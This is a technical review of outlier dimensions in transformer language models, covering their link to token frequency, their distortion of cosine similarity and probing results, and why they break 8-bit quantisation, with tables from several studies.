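The model trained on the more even frequencies lost only 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 and 31.8 for the other two, as the frequency explanation predicts. However, that model was also worse overall, because the random replacements damaged the grammar and meaning of its training text. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so the rare ones can make up at most about 30 per cent of the text, and most of the rest was open to replacement. Since a model's dependence on outliers grows as it learns, a model that learned less might depend on them less, as Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge. A fourth model, trained with as much noise but unchanged frequencies, would have separated the two explanations.

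The figures may also understate how much the third model relies on its outliers, because they come from removing only one outlier at a time. In BERT-base, removing both outliers together reduced MNLI performance by more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

Puccetti and colleagues conclude that the separator token is part of the frequency effect, but the middle row of the table is hard to reconcile with this. The model with a tenth as many separators depends on dimension 378 more than twice as heavily. They suggest that this is because it has no second outlier. Its separators were also still common, at one in every 256 tokens, or about 0.4 per cent of the text. That is almost 400 times the threshold for a common token, so the comparison is weak evidence about what would happen if separators were rare.

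### Does a small vocabulary prevent outliers?

Puccetti and colleagues found outliers in the Vision Transformer but none in the protein model ESM or the speech model wav2vec. They attribute the absence to vocabulary size, because ESM and wav2vec have only 30 to 40 "tokens", compared with tens of thousands in a language model. The Vision Transformer does not fit this argument well, because it reads image patches and has no vocabulary of input tokens.

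Later work on proteins weakens the argument further. ESM-2, a successor to ESM, has a vocabulary of 20 amino acids and a few special tokens. *Long-context Protein Language Modeling Using Bidirectional Mamba with Shared Projection Layers* (2024) found massive activations in the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, but not in a protein model of similar size built from Mamba layers, which are recurrent and do not use attention. This suggests that architecture matters as well as data. *TurboESM* (2026) also found outliers in ESM-2, most severe in layers 25 to 33. A small vocabulary therefore does not prevent large values, although large values alone do not meet the definition used by Puccetti and colleagues, which also requires that removing the dimension damage the model.

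In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found high cosine similarity between hidden states (anisotropy) in models that read single characters or bytes, and in models of speech and images. They concluded that skewed token frequencies cannot be the only cause of anisotropy. Their finding is weaker evidence about outlier dimensions, because anisotropy and outliers do not always occur together. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in wav2vec, which is anisotropic, and the Vision Transformer has outliers but low average similarity.

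### Outliers in the last layer

In a next-token model, the last layer's hidden state goes straight to the unembedding matrix. Removing a dimension from that state can only change the scores of the candidate tokens, so the dimension's role is much easier to isolate there than in the middle of the network.

Macocco and colleagues gave eight models 50,000 fragments of Wikipedia text, each 100 words long, and checked whether each model's top-ranked token was the correct next one. By their criterion, the models had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer, out of 3,584 to 5,120 total dimensions. Most of these were not outliers in earlier layers. The researchers found no massive activations in the last layer of any model, so these outlier dimensions are a different phenomenon from massive activations.

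They then zeroed the outlier dimensions and, in a separate test, zeroed everything else.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy: intact | Accuracy: outliers removed | Accuracy: only outliers kept | Distinct tokens predicted: intact | Distinct tokens: outliers removed | Distinct tokens: only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
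| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

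In the first five models, removing the outliers lowers accuracy by 5 to 18 points, while removing the same number of random dimensions changes it by at most 0.1 points. Without the outliers, the models also predict a wider range of tokens. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12B predicts "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments and "a" for another 5,015. It is still right 4.7 per cent of the time, because "the" and "a" make up 7.5 per cent of the correct answers.

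Macocco and colleagues measured the preference for frequent words across the whole vocabulary by plotting how often a model predicts each token against how often the token occurs in Wikipedia, both on logarithmic scales. If a model predicted every token in proportion to its frequency, the slope would be 1. The intact Pythia-12B has a slope of 1.35, so it predicts common tokens too often. Without the outliers, the slope falls to 0.74, and the model predicts common tokens too rarely. The slope also falls in the next four models in the table, though only from 1.23 to 1.06 in Mistral-7B.

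The last three models behave differently. OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B have few outlier dimensions and lose almost nothing without them. StableLM-2-12B loses 19 points, but its predictions become much less varied. Many models, but not all, therefore use last-layer outliers to favour common words.

### How the output matrix turns large values into common words

The score, or logit, of a candidate token $t$ is the dot product of the last hidden state $c$ and the token's row $u_t$ in the unembedding matrix. With $O$ as the set of outlier dimensions, the score splits into two parts:

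$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_{i \in O} c_i u_{ti} + \sum_{i \notin O} c_i u_{ti}$$

A large value $c_i$ has no effect on the prediction if every token has the same $u_{ti}$, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Macocco and colleagues found that the $u_{ti}$ values often correlate with token frequency in the outlier dimensions, whereas in most other dimensions the correlation is close to zero. When Pythia-12B predicts one of the words its outliers favour, the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to that word's score, roughly as much as the other 5,084 dimensions together. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers' contributions sum to almost zero.

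A derivation by Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, helps to explain why frequency would collect in such dimensions. Let $\alpha_t$ be the average probability that a model gives token $t$ over many texts, and $\bar{c}$ the average last hidden state. Then, approximately,

$$\log \alpha_t \approx \bar{c} \cdot u_t - B$$

where $B$ is about the same for all tokens. A model that predicts well must give common tokens a high average probability, so the average hidden state has to point towards their rows in the matrix. A dimension that is large and nearly constant contributes heavily to that average, which makes it a convenient place to encode frequency. Cho and colleagues confirmed the relation with a linear fit, which explained 89 per cent of the variation in $\log \alpha_t$ in GPT-2 and 86 per cent in a smaller Pythia model. Only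 a few dimensions had a strong correlation with it.

The large values appear to come from fixed parameters. In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions coincide far more often than expected by chance with extreme entries in the last feed-forward block's output matrix, and with extreme scaling factors and biases in the final LayerNorm. For example, 20 of the 39 extreme biases are in outlier dimensions. In Llama-3-8B, whose final normalisation has no bias, the feed-forward matrix seems to be the only source.

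### How other dimensions override the outliers

If the outliers are large for most inputs, the model needs some way to predict less common words. Macocco and colleagues considered two possibilities. The outliers might switch to making common words less likely when the context calls for something else. Or they might always make common words more likely, and the other dimensions outweigh them.

Macocco and colleagues examined the contexts in which Pythia-12B predicted "States". Even there, the outliers strongly raised the score of "the", by about as much as when the model predicts "the", and raised the score of "States" only modestly. The model still predicted "States" because the other dimensions added even more to that word's score. The same pattern held for other words and for the other four models with this mechanism. They therefore compare the outliers to a constant term that always favours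 common words, which the model learns to counteract with the remaining dimensions.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, add an important qualification. They looked for a single direction $d$ that, multiplied by the unembedding matrix $W$, reproduces the token frequencies $p$ of the training data, so that $\text{softmax}(Wd) \approx p$. They found one in every Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia model they examined. The last hidden state then splits into a multiple of this direction, $\lambda d$, and a remainder at right angles to it, which gives

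$$P(t \mid \text{context}) \propto p(t)^{\lambda} \, L(t)$$

where $L(t)$ comes from the remainder and depends on the context. At $\lambda = 1$, frequency has its full influence, and at $\lambda = 0$ it has none.

Liu and colleagues found that $\lambda$ is high at the start of a text and falls as context accumulates. It stays high if they shuffle the tokens, and rises again if they switch to a different article midway. The overall pull towards common words therefore varies considerably. This is compatible with the "States" result, because $\lambda$ measures the net effect of all dimensions, including those that counteract the outliers. Macocco and colleagues also gave every model 100 words of context, so they did not observe the start of a text, where $\lambda$ changes most.

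Pythia-12B developed a preference for common words before most of its outlier dimensions appeared. After 500 training steps, it had only one outlier dimension, but it already predicted words such as "the", "that" and "and" too often, and used just 667 distinct tokens. Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, the number of outlier dimensions rose from 7 to 38, though only 11 of those 38 were still outliers at the end of training. Removing the outliers lowered accuracy by 0.4 points at step 4,000, 3.3 at step 16,000 and 8.7 at the end. Macocco and colleagues infer that the model first favours common words by other means, then comes to use a few dimensions for this, leaving the rest free to respond to context.

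### Why removal has opposite effects in BERT and Pythia

Puccetti and colleagues reported what looks like the reverse result. They masked 15 per cent of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and had BERT-base fill them in. Without dimensions 308 and 381, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often. RoBERTa behaved similarly. Removing the outliers from Pythia-12B makes it predict common tokens less often. Macocco and colleagues suggested that the discrepancy might come from the type of model or the different definitions of an outlier.

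The type of model alone does not explain the difference between BERT-medium and Pythia-12B. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed the bias of the last LayerNorm before the unembedding matrix in BERT and GPT-2. This made rare words more likely and common words less likely in both models. It also raised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's average predictions and the true word frequencies, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, from 0.20 to 0.39 in BERT-base and from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2. An intervention next to the output therefore has the same effect in BERT as in Pythia-12B.

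A better explanation is where the outliers were removed. BERT has a prediction head between its last layer and its unembedding matrix. The head mixes all 768 dimensions, applies a non-linear function and normalises the result with its own LayerNorm. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed the outliers in the 12 layers before this head but left the head intact. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT-base, the vectors are almost at right angles to the frequency direction until the head adds its bias. So BERT without its outliers keeps its built-in preference for common words, but the hidden states reaching the head are badly damaged. With little usable context, the model relies on token frequency, much as intact models do when Liu and colleagues shuffle their input.

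The definitions matter mainly because they select dimensions in different places. The values in dimensions 308 and 381 track the frequency of the token BERT is reading, whereas the dimensions selected in the last layer are linked to the frequency of the token the model is about to predict.

StableLM-2-12B's outliers are also in the last layer, yet removing them makes the model favour common words even more, raising the slope from 1.27 to 1.72. The effect of a removal must therefore also depend on what the dimensions contribute in a given model, not only on their layer. A direct test would be to remove the outliers from Pythia-12B's middle layers and leave its last layer intact. If damaged context explains the BERT result, Pythia-12B should then predict common words more often too.

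## GPT-2 and text encoders: a few dimensions that decide similarity scores

Researchers and search systems usually compare two hidden states by their cosine similarity, which a few outlier dimensions can determine. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions supply 97 per cent of the average similarity between random tokens. Studies that use these scores to examine what the model represents may therefore be measuring mostly those three dimensions.

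### How one dimension can dominate

Each dimension $i$ adds one term, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, to the cosine similarity of two hidden states $u$ and $v$, so a dimension with very large values in both can outweigh all the others.

Take two vectors of 768 independent random values with mean 0 and variance 1. The positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the cosine is close to 0. Now set one dimension to 50 in both vectors. Its product is 2,500, while the other 767 products still nearly cancel. The squared length of each vector is now about 2,500 + 767 = 3,267, which gives

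$$\cos(u,v) \approx \frac{2500}{3267} \approx 0.77$$

The vectors are still unrelated in 767 dimensions, but they now look very similar. The large value also compresses the range of scores. If $c$ is the cosine over the other 767 dimensions, the full cosine is about $0.77 + 0.23c$. A pair with $c = 0.5$ scores 0.88, not far above the 0.77 of an unrelated pair.

Suppose instead that the dimension is 50 in half of all vectors and −50 in the other half. The average similarity is then close to 0 again, but unrelated pairs score about 0.77 if their signs in that dimension match and about −0.77 if they differ. A low average therefore doesn't rule out a dominant dimension.

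### The narrow cone

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of random words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, a recurrent model. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh took this anisotropy to be a property of the whole space, with all the vectors in a narrow cone, and suggested that it might be inherent in representing words in context.

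To adjust for anisotropy, Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine similarity between random words from the other measurements. After this correction, occurrences of the same word in different contexts were barely more similar than random words in GPT-2's last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers represent words in a highly context-specific way.

Timkey and van Schijndel split the average cosine similarity into its 768 terms for four models, using 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. The table shows one strongly anisotropic layer from each model.

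| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share from largest dimension | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, no dimension accounted for more than about 11 per cent of the similarity score. XLNet's dominant dimension, 667, averages 180 in the last layer, while the others average about −0.08.

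When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine, it never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of any model, so the cone exists but points along a few axes. They also repeated Ethayarajh's comparison without those dimensions, and uses of the same word in different contexts were then clearly more similar than random words in every layer. Subtracting the average had not been enough because it left the real similarity scaled down. In the worked example, subtracting 0.77 from $0.77 + 0.23c$ leaves $0.23c$, so a real similarity of 0.5 looks like 0.12.

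They also checked whether the same dimensions determine which pairs look similar. For each layer, they computed the cosines with and without the dimensions that contribute most, then squared the correlation between the two sets. In BERT's layer 11, removing one dimension left a squared correlation of 0.05, so the other 767 dimensions explain almost none of the original differences between pairs. In GPT-2's last layer, the squared correlation was 0.82 after removing one dimension and 0.23 after removing three. GPT-2's largest dimension therefore mostly adds a similar amount to every pair's score, while the next two have much more effect on which pairs score highly.

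The values in these dimensions often depend on a token's position or on whether it is punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two texts have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in later positions. Full stops also have distinctive values.

Zeroing these dimensions in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changes the predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a dimension's share of the cosine matched its effect on the output more closely in BERT than in those two models. They tested only the last four layers, one at a time.

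### Standardising each dimension

The simplest correction is to standardise each dimension separately, using its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over many tokens:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Subtracting each dimension's mean across tokens removes a constant offset, and dividing by its standard deviation stops a highly variable dimension from dominating the similarity score. LayerNorm doesn't do this, because it computes the mean and variance across the dimensions of a single token.

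Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether standardising brought the models' similarity scores closer to human ratings of how similar or related two words are, using 4,577 word pairs from four collections. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising improved the agreement with human ratings in every layer of the four models except some early layers of BERT. The last layers had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, but after standardising they agreed with the ratings about as well as the middle layers or better.

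Other corrections were less reliable. Subtracting only the mean didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers also vary widely. Subtracting the mean and then removing the top principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, worked poorly in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each value by its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardising. Ranking also needs no statistics from other texts.

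### Nineteen text encoders

A text encoder turns a sentence into one vector, often by averaging the hidden states of its tokens. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares cosine with 18 other similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven data sets. Some of the encoders were plain language models, and others had extra training to give sentences with similar meanings higher cosine similarity.

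The study describes each encoder by the share of total variance in its most variable dimension. If 768 dimensions varied equally, each would account for 0.13 per cent.

| Encoder | Variance in the top dimension | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.1% | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0% | 0.572 |
| RoBERTa-base | 8.4% | 0.954 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 2.6% | 0.406 |
| BERT-base | 1.5% | 0.549 |
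| Multilingual BERT | 0.5% | 0.445 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.3% | 0.016 |
| E5-large | 0.2% | 0.696 |

Parupudi scored each measure by its rank correlation with the correct similarity labels. For the ten encoders whose top dimension had less than 1 per cent of the variance, the best alternative scored 0.001 higher than cosine on average. For the other nine, the average gain was 0.055, and ranking the values accounted for almost all of it. The gain was largest for GPT-2, at 0.148. Across all 19 encoders, the top dimension's variance share had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the gain, or 0.91 without GPT-2.

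The average cosine was a weaker guide, with a correlation of 0.69. In E5-large, random pairs have an average cosine of 0.696, but cosine still ranks pairs well because no dimension varies much more than the others. A constant offset raises all scores without changing their order much. The type of training was also an imperfect guide. E5-Mistral benefited from other measures even though it had been trained for cosine comparisons, and multilingual BERT didn't benefit from them despite having no such training.

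Parupudi then removed the top ten principal components from the vectors of the nine encoders with a dominant dimension. Cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the other similarity measures over cosine fell by 87 per cent. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10 per cent. Removing the top components therefore helped more than switching to another measure, but cosine still scored well below the 0.602 it achieved on the other ten encoders. On those ten, removing the top components lowered the score by 0.014, because their main directions carry useful information.

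More recent models differ widely, so researchers need to check the one they are using. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the top dimension held 1 to 17 per cent of the variance, and 9 per cent on average. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the average cosine between hidden states from different prompts was about 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models but 0.8 in the Pythia model.

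### Do the large dimensions carry information?

A dimension that distorts similarity scores can still hold useful information. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on five binary GLUE tasks. They then tried to predict the answer from a single dimension of the last layer's sentence vector by comparing its value with a threshold fitted on training data. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

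| Model | Full model | Most variable dimension | Best single dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 | 81.9 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 | 82.2 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 | 87.7 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2 | 65.8 | 67.6 |

On film reviews, GPT-2's most variable dimension alone gave 91.7 per cent accuracy, against 91.8 for the full model. In BERT and RoBERTa, the most variable dimension did much worse, but another dimension, usually also one with high variance, came close to the full model. The last column is somewhat inflated because it reports the best result from hundreds of dimensions. The averages also include tasks on which some models barely beat guessing. On MRPC, for example, always choosing the more common answer gives 68.4 per cent, and Pythia-160M's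 most variable dimension gave 68.3.

These results show that fine-tuning can store an answer in one dimension, but not what that dimension encoded beforehand. Fine-tuning pushes the two classes apart, which adds variance to any dimension that separates them. In BERT, the number of dimensions with at least five times the average variance rose from 2 before fine-tuning to 62 across all the fine-tuned versions. GPT-2 provides better evidence that existing outliers carry information, because the same three dimensions varied most before and after fine-tuning.

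Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, tested newer models without further fine-tuning. They zeroed one dimension at a time in every layer and gave the models multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Zeroing the dimension whose removal was most harmful for each subject lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 73.3 to 22.0 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. Gemma-2-2B's fell from 56.5 to 42.0 per cent. Each subject had only 50 test questions, so one answer changes a subject's score by 2 points, and the small drops from zeroing lower-ranked dimensions mean little.

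Roh and colleagues also checked which tokens had the highest values. In a biology question, Gemma's dimension 334 averaged 2,048 across layers at the beginning-of-text token and about 130 to 147 on words such as "biology" and "Krebs". In mathematics questions, it was high on mathematical terms. They conclude that the dimension detects the topic. The same dimension may hold a huge value at the first token and smaller, more informative values elsewhere.

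The evidence for a topic detector is limited, however. Biology questions contain many biology terms, so a list of top tokens can easily look specialised. The accuracy test is also inconclusive, because it replaced the values with zero instead of their mean. The models may have failed only because this removed a constant they needed.

### Locating linguistic properties in single dimensions

Researchers looking for individual dimensions that encode tense or negation often train a linear classifier and rank the dimensions by the size of their weights. This can rank an outlier too low, because a dimension with values 50 times larger than the others needs only one-fiftieth of the weight to have the same effect on the classifier's output. Multiplying each weight by the dimension's value overrates outliers, which was the weakness of Luo and colleagues' test for token position. Standardising the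 dimensions before training reduces both problems.

Correlated dimensions remain a problem because a classifier can divide the weight among them in many ways. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, therefore selected dimensions by how well they predict a property on held-out data. They fitted a normal distribution to the hidden states for each value of the property, such as past and present tense, which gives a classifier for any subset of dimensions without retraining. Across 36 languages, about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions were enough on average to recover a reasonable amount of grammatical information.

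Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, compared pairs of sentences that differ in one property, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". They scored each dimension mostly by a rank test on the differences within pairs, and this test doesn't depend on the dimension's scale. For negation in BERT, a classifier using 11 dimensions reached 95 per cent of the accuracy of one using all of them. Dimensions 308 and 381 are not in the top ten for any property, although outlier positions vary between copies of BERT.

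Karwa and Singh's GPT-2 results call for more caution. One dimension was enough to reach the same level when distinguishing active from passive voice, but the 25 dimensions chosen for intensifiers such as "surprisingly" also identified voice with 99 per cent accuracy. A dimension that predicts many unrelated properties may reflect something they share, such as sentence length. Karwa and Singh averaged the hidden states over each sentence, which can make a dimension's value depend on length. If the first token holds 3,000 in one dimension and the other tokens hold almost nothing, the average is about 500 for six tokens and 429 for seven. Leaving out the first token and matching sentences for length would test this explanation.

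Whitening goes further than standardising, because it also removes the correlations between dimensions. For two directions $r$ and $s$, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses the whitened cosine

$$\cos_w(r,s)=\frac{r^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}{\sqrt{(r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r)(s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, with a small constant added to its diagonal. Estimating $\Sigma$ well takes many more samples than there are dimensions. The paper used 600, so its results may depend on the added constant.

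Such corrections can change a study's conclusions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applied whitening before testing seven models for biased word associations, and some statistically significant effects disappeared while others emerged. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites recent evidence that more even variance across dimensions helps some tasks and not others. A claim that a particular dimension encodes a property is better supported if it holds with both raw and standardised values, and if replacing that dimension with its mean changes the model's behaviour on that property more than on others.

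## Models of 6.7 billion parameters: outlier features and the failure of 8-bit quantisation

Dimensions that dominate similarity scores also make a model harder to compress. Language models usually store each number in 16 bits. Converting the numbers to 8-bit integers halves the memory and lets graphics processors multiply large matrices faster. Dettmers and colleagues found that the standard conversion badly damaged the largest models they tested, and traced the damage to at most seven dimensions. They called these dimensions emergent because they seemed to appear in every layer once models reached about 6.7 billion parameters. Later researchers have disputed whether model size is the cause.

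### Absolute-maximum quantisation

An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values. Absolute-maximum quantisation uses the 255 from −127 to 127, and stretches the data so that the largest absolute value lands on one end of that range:

$$q_i = \text{round}\left(s\,x_i\right), \qquad s = \frac{127}{\max_k |x_k|}$$

Dividing $q_i$ by the scale $s$ approximately recovers $x_i$. For the values 0.4, 0.7, −1.2 and 60, the scale is 127/60, or about 2.12. Without the 60, it would be 127/1.2, or about 105.8.

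| Original value | Integer, with the 60 | Recovered | Integer, without the 60 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.47 | 42 | 0.397 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.47 | 74 | 0.699 |
| −1.2 | −3 | −1.42 | −127 | −1.2 |
| 60 | 127 | 60 | | |

If the largest value is an outlier of 60, neighbouring points on the 8-bit grid are 0.47 apart. The outlier keeps its value, but 0.4 and 0.7 are rounded to the same number, and anything smaller than about 0.24 in magnitude becomes zero. In the models that Dettmers and colleagues studied, ordinary dimensions usually hold values between −3.5 and 3.5, and all of these are rounded to 15 of the 255 integers.

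### Why a separate scale for each token does not help

The obvious remedy is to use more than one scale. The input to a block is a matrix $X$ with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, and the block multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. If each token $t$ has its own scale $s_t$ and each output $o$ has its own scale $r_o$, then

$$(XW)_{to} = \sum_j X_{tj}W_{jo} \approx \frac{1}{s_t\,r_o}\sum_j \hat{X}_{tj}\hat{W}_{jo}$$

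where the hats mark the 8-bit integers. Dettmers and colleagues call this vector-wise quantisation. It is cheap because both scales stand outside the sum, so the processor can add up integer products and rescale once at the end.

If the value of 60 occurred at a single token, as massive activations do, separate scales would let every other token keep its fine grid. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 8-bit conversion of Llama 3 works poorly with one scale for the whole matrix, and that the model uses a scale for each row instead.

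An outlier feature, however, occupies a column. Most tokens have a large value in that dimension, so the outlier sets the scale for most rows, and the other values in those rows lose precision as before.

A scale for each dimension would avoid the rounding problem but make the multiplication slow. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) explain why in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*. The scale $s_j$ now differs from term to term, so it has to stay inside the sum:

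$$(XW)_{to} \approx \frac{1}{r_o}\sum_j \frac{1}{s_j}\hat{X}_{tj}\hat{W}_{jo}$$

The processor would have to rescale at every step, which defeats the purpose of integer arithmetic. (Later methods get round this by moving part of the scale into the weights beforehand.)

### The earlier failure in BERT

Bondarenko and colleagues had found the same problem a year earlier in the much smaller BERT-base. Converting its weights and activations to 8 bits lowered its average score on eight GLUE tasks from 83.06 to 71.03. Nearly all of the loss came from the activations, since converting only the weights gave an average of 83.23. The score on QNLI, a task with two possible answers, fell from 91.6 to 52.3, little better than guessing.

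The next experiment left one type of activation at a time in full precision. The sum formed when the feed-forward block adds its output to the residual stream mattered most. With everything in 8 bits, the model scored 42.7 on MNLI in this experiment, and keeping only that sum in full precision restored the score to 82.6. The outliers in the sum were confined to a few dimensions, which were the same across many inputs.

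Their best remedy without retraining was a compromise between one scale for all 768 dimensions and one for each. They sorted the dimensions by range so that the outliers ended up together, then split the dimensions into six equal groups and gave each group its own scale. The GLUE average recovered to 82.45.

Another possible remedy is to ignore the outliers when choosing the scale and clip them to the grid's range. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reproduced the failure of BERT-base on QNLI and found that setting the scale from a percentile did not recover the accuracy, so the outliers' magnitudes must be preserved.

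### Ten models from three families

Dettmers and colleagues applied their criterion for an outlier feature, with its cut-off of 6, to four GPT-2 models, five models that Meta trained with its Fairseq software, and GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI. The table lists the models from worst to best perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. The last column gives the median value of each model's most common outlier.

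| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
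| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

According to the paper's main text, the share of affected layers rises from 65 to 100 per cent between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the share of affected tokens rises from 35 to 75 per cent. The table gives slightly lower figures for the 6-billion model. In the 6.7-billion model, a text of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values across the network, or about 73 per token, all in the same six dimensions.

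The outliers also get larger as models grow. In a blog post, *llm int8 and emergent features*, Dettmers (2022) puts their size at about 15 in a 6-billion-parameter model, 60 at 13 billion and 95 in Meta's OPT-66B.

### Setting the outlier features to zero

To test whether the models depend on these dimensions, Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero in the hidden states that enter the attention blocks. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 per cent, which would take the 6.7-billion-parameter model from 13.3 to between 93 and 146. Removing seven random dimensions raised perplexity by 0.1 per cent.

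They also measured how concentrated attention was by recording the largest weight each head gave to any token. For this test, they removed the outliers from one layer at a time so that damage from earlier layers could not build up. The average largest weight fell from about 40 to about 20 per cent. Removing random dimensions instead reduced it by at most 0.3 per cent.

In the 6.7-billion model, half the values of the most common outlier lie between −44 and −35, and most outlier features keep the same sign throughout, so zeroing them may mainly remove a constant. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) compares zeroing a dimension with replacing it by its average over tokens in a transformer of 1.3 billion parameters. Zeroing the largest dimension in the input to the attention blocks raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70. Averaging it raised perplexity only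 to 16.89, so this model, at least, uses the dimension almost entirely as a constant.

In the same experiment, deleting the dimension only where the model computes queries and keys gave a perplexity of 280.51, while deleting it only where the model computes values gave 16.86. So the constant mainly helps determine which tokens receive attention.

Dettmers suggests, more speculatively, that large models use such constant outliers to discard irrelevant features. If a dimension always holds a large value of known sign, any later layer can multiply it by a suitable weight to push a chosen feature far below zero, where the next non-linear function removes it. The result with averages is compatible with this idea but doesn't test it.

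### Mixed-precision decomposition

Since the outliers occupy so few dimensions, Dettmers and colleagues handled them separately. Their method, LLM.int8(), carries out each matrix multiplication in five steps:

1. It finds the set $O$ of dimensions in which at least one token has a value larger than 6 in magnitude.
2. It takes those columns out of $X$, and the matching rows out of $W$.
3. It multiplies these two small matrices in 16-bit precision.
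4. It converts the remaining columns and rows to 8-bit integers, with one scale for each token and one for each output, multiplies them, and divides by the scales.
5. It adds the two results.

In the notation used above,

$$(XW)_{to} \approx \sum_{j\in O} X_{tj}W_{jo} + \frac{1}{s_t\,r_o}\sum_{j\notin O}\hat{X}_{tj}\hat{W}_{jo}$$

Splitting the sum introduces no error, because a matrix product is already a sum over dimensions. It reduces the rounding error because the scales $s_t$ no longer depend on the outliers. In the earlier example, the 60 would go into the first sum and the other three values would be quantised on the fine grid. More than 99.9 per cent of the values still go through the 8-bit multiplication.

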